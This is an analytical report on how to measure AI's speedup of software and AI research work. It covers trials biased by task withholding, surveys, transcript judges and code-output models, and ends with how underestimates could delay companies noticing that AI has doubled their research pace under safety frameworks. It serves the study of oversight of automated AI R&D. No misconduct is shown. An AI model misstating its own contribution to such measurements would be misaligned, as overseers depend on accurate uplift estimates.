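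Comparing two models doesn't measure uplift as defined here. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they are without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.9 times their speed without AI, Fable 5 would make them only 1.6 times as fast. Somebody has to do the task without AI to find out which is right.

Researchers could make fixed tasks more realistic by drawing them at random from a project's public list of open issues. A maintainer could still refuse an issue, but the researchers would see the refusal. The list would leave out work that nobody writes up, and probably many urgent fixes that somebody finishes the same day.

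### Randomizing people instead of tasks

In a person-level trial, each participant may use AI either for every task or for none. The largest example covers 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), access to AI raised productivity by 26% on average, but most of the gain went to junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that developers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, submitted 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture.

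These trials covered people's ordinary work, so nobody had to submit a list of tasks. But counting pull requests brings back the problem of measuring output, which METR had tried to avoid by timing tasks.

Timing tasks doesn't work well in a person-level trial either, because people can postpone them. Suppose two similar developers each work a 40-hour week, with plenty of one-hour fixes to do and one issue that would take 20 hours by hand or 2 hours with AI. AI makes no difference to the fixes. The developer with AI finishes the long issue and 38 fixes. The developer without AI puts off the long issue until the trial is over and finishes 40 fixes. The average completed task takes 3% longer with AI, even though the developer with AI did work that would have taken 58 hours by hand.

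If the researchers ask for a list of tasks before assigning people, a developer can leave the long issue off it. Randomizing people therefore removes the task filter only if the trial covers all their work and lasts too long for them to postpone much of it.

Longer trials are harder to recruit for. METR expects randomizing by person to worsen the selection in who joins, since a participant risks losing AI for all of their tasks instead of half. Suppose AI makes a third of developers twice as fast and the rest 1.2 times as fast, for a geometric mean speedup of 1.42. If everyone in the first group refuses to join, the measured speedup will be 1.2. A company can avoid this selection by randomly deciding which employees get access to a new tool, as long as they don't already have something similar.

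Person-level trials are also less precise, because tasks from the same person tend to be similar. If each person does m tasks, and the log times of two tasks by the same person have a correlation of r after adjusting for forecasts, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. The table applies this to a trial the size of METR's first, with 16 developers, 246 tasks and a measured slowdown of 19%.

| Correlation r | Variance factor | 95% interval for the time change | Developers needed to restore the precision |
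|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +2% to +38% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | −6% to +50% | 39 |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | −16% to +68% | 85 |

The real intervals would be slightly wider, because eight people in each group are too few for the usual approximation.

Recruiting that many specialists is expensive. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time cost too much. The control group also needs a clear definition. An interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete and other editing tools before Copilot, so a trial always measures AI against some other technology.

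Keeping the two groups apart is hard when they work together. A developer without AI may have to spend time reviewing code that a colleague's agent wrote, which makes AI look better. Or she may use a tool that the colleague built with AI, which makes AI look worse. The interviewees suggested recruiting people from different places, staggering their schedules, and giving the control group laptops that block AI sites.

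Using people who have just lost AI as the control group creates a further problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of working with AI, people who lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

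Nobody knows whether this carries over to programmers with ten years' experience. If it does, an uplift trial could overstate AI's benefit. Suppose a task takes four hours with AI, five hours without it for someone used to working by hand, and six hours for someone who has just lost AI. The trial would measure a speedup factor of 1.5 instead of 1.25. The larger figure is right for how much a company would slow down if its AI tools failed tomorrow, but too high for how much faster it works than it would if AI had never existed.

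METR's task-level trials could have the same bias, since developers switched between the two conditions. Some of them left AI-disallowed tasks unfinished, possibly in part because they gave up more easily.

### Shorter and better-paid trials

METR has suggested that more people would comply with a short, intensive trial, possibly at higher pay. It has not published a trial of this kind in which developers bring their own tasks.

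In the earlier model of METR's pay cut, a developer submits a task if the hourly pay w satisfies

w > c × (T₀ − T₁)/(T₀ + T₁),

where c is the cost to her of each extra hour and T₀ and T₁ are the expected hours without and with AI. The fraction is always below 1, so paying her c an hour is enough for any task, however much time she expects AI to save. If an extra hour costs her $300, she would submit the 20-hour issue for about $245 an hour. The researchers would pay her an average of $2,700 for it.

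Higher pay should therefore reduce withholding based on expected uplift. It has less effect on high-stakes tasks, where c can be very large and users may bear much of the cost.

A short trial also makes postponement easy. Few developers would put off a big issue for three months, but many could put it off for two days. The researchers would then miss the task even though nobody had withheld it. Researchers could choose the two days at random and announce them at the last minute, though busy people might not agree to that. Some tasks, such as one that takes 20 hours by hand, wouldn't fit into two ordinary working days anyway.

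The AI is also less likely to change partway through a short trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model refuse more requests after an update while the team was still designing its experiment, and the team could no longer get the old version. In a study lasting months, some participants may use a different system from others without the researchers knowing. But a trial of a day or two can't show what people would achieve after six months of practice with a new tool.

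### Phased roll-outs inside firms

Companies often give a new tool to some teams before others. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought researchers should make more use of these staggered rollouts, because companies can rarely give a tool to everyone at once. If something unrelated to the work determines who goes first, such as a limit on server capacity, the teams still waiting form a control group. Nobody has to volunteer to give up AI or submit tasks.

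If managers start with their most enthusiastic engineers, though, the selection is of teams instead of tasks. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes Zoominfo's roll-out of Copilot, which began with a trial by 126 engineers and grew to more than 400 developers. The median reduction in time was 20%. That figure would be a good guide to the effect on other developers only if the 126 were typical of them and the company measured the time saved instead of asking people to estimate it.

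Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, instead used differences in when companies adopted AI. Their data cover about 300 million work events, including code changes, calendar events and progress on planned tasks, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at firms that adopt AI with the change over the same period at firms that haven't yet adopted it. If pull requests rise from 100 to 140 at the adopters and from 100 to 117 at the others, the estimated effect is 23 pull requests.

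| Measure | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects were statistically significant for agents, but only the effect on commits was significant for assistants. The number of issues firms resolved rose by a small and statistically insignificant amount, so it is not clear that they finished more work. For agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They found no sign that the issues had become longer. Code reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often, so reviewers seem to have become a bottleneck.

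METR's trials would miss most of this bottleneck, because they don't count the reviewer's time. A trial could find a large speedup for individual developers in a company whose output has hardly changed.

Task withholding can't affect Chen and Stratton's estimates, because the data include work that nobody chose for a study. Chen and Stratton instead assume that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without the tools. They argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots took. Firms that were growing quickly might still have finished these steps sooner, in which case some of the extra code would be due to growth. The estimates also average over everyone at a firm, including people who didn't use the tools, so they understate the effect on those who did.

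Most software firms have now adopted some form of AI, so studies of future roll-outs will mostly compare a new model with an older one, as METR's pilot did.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys don't require participants to submit tasks, because respondents give an estimate for all of their work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR also asked respondents three questions about the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

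In this survey, the selection is in who responds. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR recruited others through its staff's contacts and social media. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so the median gains would be too high if heavy users were also more likely to respond. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in METR's first trial had misjudged their own gains.

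The answers themselves are a bigger problem. METR worded two of the value questions so that one answer should be roughly the reciprocal of the other, but the answers noticeably departed from that relationship. This suggests that people find it hard to imagine their work without AI, even when they answer in good faith. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports another such estimate, from scientists who thought the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI.

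Surveys generally show larger gains than experiments, but METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, when AI was much weaker. Only METR's first trial compared self-reported and measured effects for the same people and tasks, and its developers mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

### Transcripts of work that people gave to AI

METR's study of 5,305 Claude Code sessions gave speedup factors of about 1.5 to 13. It covers only work that staff did with AI, so it leaves out meetings and work done by hand, but it includes the kind of issue a developer would withhold from a trial.

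Deng gave a language model a shortened transcript of each session and had it estimate how long the successful parts of the work would have taken without AI. Deng told the model to ignore failed tasks and time spent setting up agents.

She checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members had estimated the time for 26 of their own sessions, and another had estimated it for eight sessions from the finished code and issues alone. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones and correlated well with them (0.83 on a log scale). This is accurate enough to tell a factor of 1 from a factor of 10, but not 1.5 from 2.5. The check also only compares guesses with other guesses, because nobody did the work by hand.

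The time with AI is uncertain too. Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each one in which the person typed a message to Claude Code. If someone types for 20 minutes and then reads the code for an hour without typing, the method may count only 20 of the 80 minutes. If the task would have taken 160 minutes by hand, the speedup factor would then come out at 8 instead of 2.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a similar method to finished code by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It used three models to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% is only about two days, but the share was also low, at around 1%, in the second half of 2025.

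These data include merged work whether or not the contributor used AI, so they avoid the filter in Deng's study. They leave out code that nobody merged, and they still depend on the judges' estimates. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI regards the results as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

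### How long does a task take when agents run in parallel?

Most of these methods require a measure of how long a task took, which is hard to define when a developer has several agents working at once. Suppose an issue takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes giving instructions, the agent runs for an hour, and she spends 10 minutes checking the result. If she starts four agents one after another and checks each result in turn, she finishes all four issues in 105 minutes.

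| What the researchers count | With AI | By hand | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issue at a time, from start to finish | 75 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.80 |
| Four at once, average from start to finish of each issue | 82.5 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.73 |
| Four at once, from the first start to the last finish | 105 minutes | 240 minutes | 2.29 |
| Only the minutes she spends on the four issues | 60 minutes | 240 minutes | 4.00 |

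AI looks like a slowdown or a fourfold speedup, depending on what the researchers count. The last row is right if she can do other work as productively as usual during the 45 minutes of waiting, and 2.29 is right if she does nothing else in that time. Most people are probably somewhere in between, since switching back and forth takes effort.

In a task-level trial, she might fill the 45 minutes with an AI-disallowed issue. The agents would then interrupt her work on that issue, and the time it took would depend on the coin flips for the other four. The analysis assumes that this doesn't happen.

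Deng counted each ten-minute window only once, no matter how many sessions the person was using. This is close to the last row of the table. The staff member with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Deng thinks running more agents may have raised the factor substantially, but the extra tasks may have been worth less. She recommends that future trials let people work on several issues at once, or assign larger issues that suit several agents.

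Researchers could also randomize whole days or weeks and measure everything the developer finishes in each. They would no longer have to split her time between tasks. But she could still select tasks by postponing her most AI-dependent work until a period when she can use AI.

### Can trials and transcripts bracket the truth?

A trial that misses AI-dependent tasks may underestimate the speedup, and an estimate from transcripts may be too high. If both cover the same person, the true speedup might lie between the two estimates. The following example uses an invented month of a developer's work.

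| Work | Hours with AI available | Hours without AI | In the trial? | In the transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes she does by hand anyway | 40 | 40 | Yes | No |
| Small fixes she does with AI | 40 | 52 | Yes | Yes |
| Large issues she gives to agents | 20 | 120 | No | Yes |
| All work | 100 | 212 | | |

The trial covers only the small fixes and gives a speedup factor of 92/80, or 1.15. The transcripts give 172/60, or 2.87. The factor for all of her work is 2.12, which lies between these two estimates.

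The upper end of the bracket is easier to defend. Let F be the speedup factor on the work she does with AI, and h the share of her hours that she spends on it. If the rest of her work takes equally long whether or not she has AI, the factor for everything is

hF + (1 − h).

This can't exceed F as long as AI saves time on the work she uses it for. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI at a factor of 4 and another four in meetings, which makes the overall factor 2.5. In the invented month, h is 0.6, and the formula gives 2.12. So if researchers know F and how she divides her time, they can correct exactly for the selection in the transcripts. They can't do this for a trial, because the trial contains no information about the tasks she withheld.

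In practice, F comes from a judge that may be wrong. If the judge estimated 60 hours for the large issues instead of 120, the transcripts would give a factor of 1.87, below the true 2.12. Deng's check suggests that underestimates are less common than overestimates, which would leave the upper end valid but too high. The formula also fails if AI slows down other work. For instance, in a company where everyone has agents, she may spend more hours reviewing her colleagues' code.

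The lower end of the bracket is too high if she withholds mainly high-stakes tasks that AI doesn't speed up. If 60 hours of such work replaced the large issues, the factor for all her work would fall to 1.09, while the trial would still give 1.15. The lower end could also be too high if she has become slower at working without AI, because that would inflate the trial's estimate. The bracket is for time, so the value of her work may have risen by less than the lower end.

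Chance can also shift the bracket's upper and lower limits. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates how much the results might vary if researchers repeated METR's first trial. If AI's average effect varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, 95% of the results would fall between a 55% reduction in time and a 193% increase. One trial with 16 developers therefore gives an unreliable lower limit, even if nobody withholds tasks.

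METR's trials and transcripts cover different people, but Deng suggests checking the transcript method against a randomized trial, which would produce both numbers for the same group. The trial could also test the judge properly, because researchers would know how long each AI-disallowed task took by hand. The judge could estimate that time from the finished code, as in Epoch AI's study. If its estimates were 50% too high on average, the researchers could divide its estimates for the withheld tasks by 1.5. They would have to assume the same percentage error on a 20-hour issue as on a two-hour one, because developers would still withhold the long issues from the trial.

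## What can these trials say about the automation of AI research?

Uplift trials can measure how much AI speeds up the coding tasks that researchers are willing to risk doing without it. To estimate the effect on the pace of AI progress, we first have to generalize from those tasks to all of a researcher's coding. We also need to know how much of a researcher's job is coding, and how much a laboratory with limited computing power gains from faster researchers. Withholding matters most in the first step, and the resulting error carries through to the final estimate.

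### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose a trial at an AI company finds a speedup factor of 1.5 on coding tasks, but the participating researchers withheld the tasks where AI helps most, and the factor for all their coding is 2. Suppose also that coding takes half their time and AI doesn't help with the other half. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the simplest one economists use for combining two kinds of work, researcher uplift is the square root of the coding factor.

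The last row of the table uses the formula that Kwa borrows from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The formula multiplies researcher uplift, raised to the power 0.55, by the growth in computing power, raised to the power 0.45. Computing power stays the same in this row.

| | From the submitted tasks | From all coding |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on coding | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Researcher uplift | 1.22 | 1.41 |
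| Pace of AI progress | 1.12 | 1.21 |

The gap between the columns narrows from 33% to 8%, but the effect shrinks too. On the log scale, the trial's estimate is about 58% of the true effect in every row.

The later steps have problems too. METR's participants maintained public software, while staff at AI companies have unreleased models and can run them on far more computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who puts the difference at something like 10,000 times. Research code may also suit AI better, because a script for one experiment doesn't need the upkeep of a million-line library.

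Researchers also choose experiments and interpret results, and a trial of coding tasks does not measure how well AI does either. Anthropic has tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's success rate was 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Better choices could save weeks of failed experiments, but there is no obvious way to convert these percentages into a speedup factor.

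The most disputed step is estimating how much a researcher's uplift speeds up a whole laboratory. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of progress requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5, and criticizes Anthropic for an estimate that implies about 40. If the relationship follows a power law in each case, a researcher uplift of 4 would multiply the pace of progress by 2.1, 1.8 or 1.3, respectively. These results differ by much more than the gap in the last row of the table, so even a perfect trial would leave most of the uncertainty about the laboratory's pace.

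### Eight times as much code

In a July 2026 note, Kwa starts from a company's total output instead of task times. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asks how much more research each person must be doing as a result.

Let M be the factor by which code output has risen, β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U the researcher uplift. If AI helps only with code, the Cobb-Douglas model gives

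U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. Kwa then checks whether this depends on how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas model, lower if code is of little use without the other work, and higher if code can replace it. If g is the speedup on an hour of coding, and researchers divide their time as productively as they can, then

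U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Kwa solves these equations for the g and U that fit an eightfold rise in code.

| σ | Speedup on coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code can't replace other work, researchers spend less of the day coding, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If code can replace other work, they code for most of the day and need a smaller speedup. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases, partly by luck, because σ has almost no effect on it when M is close to e², or about 7.4.

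Kwa thinks values of σ much below 0.5 are implausible. At 0.3, researchers would code about 114 times as fast as before and spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. The cube root of 8 is 2, so in the Cobb-Douglas model researcher uplift is above 2 only if β is more than a third. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable, and reports substantial uncertainty about it.

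Kwa also tries a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, and gets an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. In this version, withholding could badly bias a trial in either direction. If researchers spent half their coding time on each kind before AI, the model implies speedup factors of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code, and a researcher uplift of 2.49. A trial would measure a speedup of 22.6 if researchers withheld all their high-stakes code, and 2.8 if they withheld all their low-stakes code because they expected AI to save so much time on it.

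Task withholding cannot affect a count of merged code, but Kwa's method relies on lines of code, the kind of output measure that METR designed its trials to avoid. Data from the early-2025 trial suggest that developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per pull request when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If AI inflates Anthropic's line count to the same extent, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

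Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, so the later growth can't come mainly from replacing concise human code with wordier AI code.

Others at METR disagree about how much the note shows. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's developer trials, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa has put too much weight on one metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much useful code. That gives an uplift of only 1.6 in the Cobb-Douglas model.

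A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's note raised a different objection. Faster coding had made it easier for the commenter's team to test product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, much of the extra code may go into testing ideas that fail.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5. The uplift could be higher if AI also helps with other work. Making the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast would raise the Cobb-Douglas figure from 2.83 to 3.22.

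### What the companies report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, which people still supervised.

The speedup from Claude depends on more than its share of the work. If Claude did 26% of a fixed amount of work without taking up any human time, and people did the rest at their old speed, they would finish in 74% of the time, a speedup factor of 1.35. The real speedup could be lower because supervising Claude takes time and some of the 26% may be Cadillac tasks that nobody would have done by hand. It could also be higher because Claude helps with work that people lead.

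According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

This estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

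METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Globaia, summarizing the assessment, adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

Task withholding can't bias a measurement that starts from finished models. The weak point is the 80% figure, because there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

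Google DeepMind also credits AI for some of its recent progress. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

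But "a major factor" isn't a measurement, and even a measured change in pace from one year to the next can give the wrong idea of how much AI helps. AI can be helping a great deal while the pace stays steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed because the remaining problems are harder. A trial avoids this problem by comparing work done with and without AI in the same month.

### Why withholding could be worse inside an AI company

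Large training runs make some tasks too expensive to randomize. Suppose a fault stalls a run on 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. An engineer expects to fix it in one hour with AI or five without. Each hour of delay wastes $30,000, so randomizing the task with even odds would cost the company $60,000 on average. No plausible bonus would make up for that loss. The engineer's manager would probably withhold the task even if the engineer was willing to submit it.

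Deadlines have a similar effect, since a fix that arrives after a model's release may be worth little. The most important tasks may also belong to a few people who understand a particular part of the training process. Even if all of them joined a trial, they might do too few comparable tasks for a reliable estimate.

Working without AI on one task also takes time away from a researcher's other work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Suppose a researcher can get three hours' worth of manual work done in each hour she spends directing agents. If a task takes 20 hours without AI and two with it, being assigned to do it without AI takes 18 extra hours. In that time, she could have directed agents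 to do other work that would take her 54 hours by hand. She therefore has a strong reason to withhold the task from the trial, even if nobody is waiting for the result.

Agents also finish some tasks with almost no human time, and a few of these can account for most of the average speedup. If a task would take ten hours by hand but needs only five minutes of a researcher's attention with an agent, the speedup in human time is 120-fold. Suppose one task in ten is like this and AI makes no difference to the other nine. The geometric mean speedup over all ten is 1.6-fold, but if the researcher withholds that one task, the trial will show no speedup.

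Code written by colleagues' agents would also slow down the AI-disallowed tasks, probably more than on an open-source project. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A researcher could take very long to understand such code without AI, and the trial would then overstate AI's benefit.

### What could a company learn from its own trial?

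*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial that Google ran on 96 of its own software engineers, who all worked on the same complex task. AI reduced the time they took by an estimated 21% or so, with a wide confidence interval. The engineers could not withhold tasks because the trial assigned the task, but it did not cover AI research or modern agents. No AI company seems to have published a trial in which its researchers submit their own tasks.

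Anthropic has mostly surveyed, interviewed or observed its staff. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and examined their use of Claude Code. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. Tracking the same people is better than comparing enthusiasts with sceptics, but people may adopt a tool just when they start a project that suits it.

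Safety decisions have sometimes relied on weaker evidence, such as small surveys. According to METR, the surveys in the documents that accompanied Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

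A trial would be most useful as a check on such surveys. In March 2026, the median respondent to Anthropic's survey reported four times as much output with AI. If the same people also made forecasts for some randomized tasks and then completed them, the company would learn how far off their beliefs were, at least for ordinary work. The error measured on two-hour bug fixes might not carry over to month-long projects, but a correction based on it would be better than none.

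Researchers could also use the results to test other methods. They could have the models that rate Anthropic's work estimate how long the AI-disallowed tasks took, then compare the estimates with the recorded times. They could also count the lines of code in each condition for tasks specified in advance. Rush and Kwa disagree partly about how wordy AI code is, and the best data they have come from ten developers who used early-2025 tools.

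Measuring the speedup on routine coding would also be useful, but it would not determine researcher uplift. Even if a trial correctly found that AI makes all of a researcher's coding eight times as fast, the uplift in Kwa's model, with half of pre-AI time spent on coding, would be 2.2 if σ is 0.5, 2.8 if it is 1 and 4.5 if it is 2. Kwa therefore prefers data on total code output, which also reflect how people rearrange their time. A company could combine both measures and check the result against records of how its researchers spend their days.

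METR has recommended cheaper improvements, such as asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work instead of asking employees about their own speed. It also expects trials to get more expensive, because the extra effort of working without AI grows as AI improves. A company might do best to run a small trial on routine tasks and use the results to correct its surveys.

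### What a low estimate does to a safety threshold

Several companies' safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that should trigger extra precautions, include thresholds for the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for AI that substantially accelerates progress compared with historical rates, but gives no number.

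The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold at the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of its "Critical" level is that developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. An uplift trial bears most directly on the "High" threshold, which concerns individual researchers. But OpenAI's baseline is what its researchers could do in 2024, when they already had some AI, so a trial that compares AI with no AI would overstate the change.

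Anthropic seems to be close to its threshold. In April 2026, it said it was well short of doubling the speed of its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who reads the later assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it by a factor of 1.8, so small errors could change whether the company is judged to have reached a doubling.

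Other warning signs are also becoming less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between its strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Companies may therefore rely more on estimates of uplift while withholding is making the trials less reliable.

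The table shows what could happen if a company used a biased trial to decide whether it had reached a doubling. It assumes that the trial captures a fixed share of the true log uplift, that Greenblatt's formula is right, and that researcher uplift doubles every year.

| Share of log uplift the trial captures | Estimated pace when the true pace is 2 | True pace when the estimate reaches 2 | Delay in noticing |
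|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.87 | 2.16 | 2 months |
| 75% | 1.68 | 2.52 | 7 months |
| 50% | 1.41 | 4.00 | 22 months |

In the last row, AI would have quadrupled the pace of progress by the time the company noticed a doubling. A loss of half the log uplift is about what the earlier model predicted for a developer who withholds 30% of her tasks and is good at judging where AI helps. The fourfold figure doesn't depend on the exponent in Greenblatt's formula, but the length of the delay does.

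If a company knows that its estimate can only be too low, a result above the threshold is a good reason to act, but a result below it is not evidence that the company is safe. To draw reassurance from a trial, the company would need to log the withheld tasks, make a worst-case estimate for them, and find that even the worst case falls below the threshold.

Withholding could also trigger the precautions too early. If researchers mainly held back high-stakes tasks that AI barely speeds up, the trial would overstate their uplift, and the company might delay a model unnecessarily. How much that matters depends on how much harm a delay would do compared with missing a real doubling. Anthropic's threshold exists because a missed doubling could leave safety work far behind, so a company that can't tell which tasks are missing should probably worry more about an underestimate.
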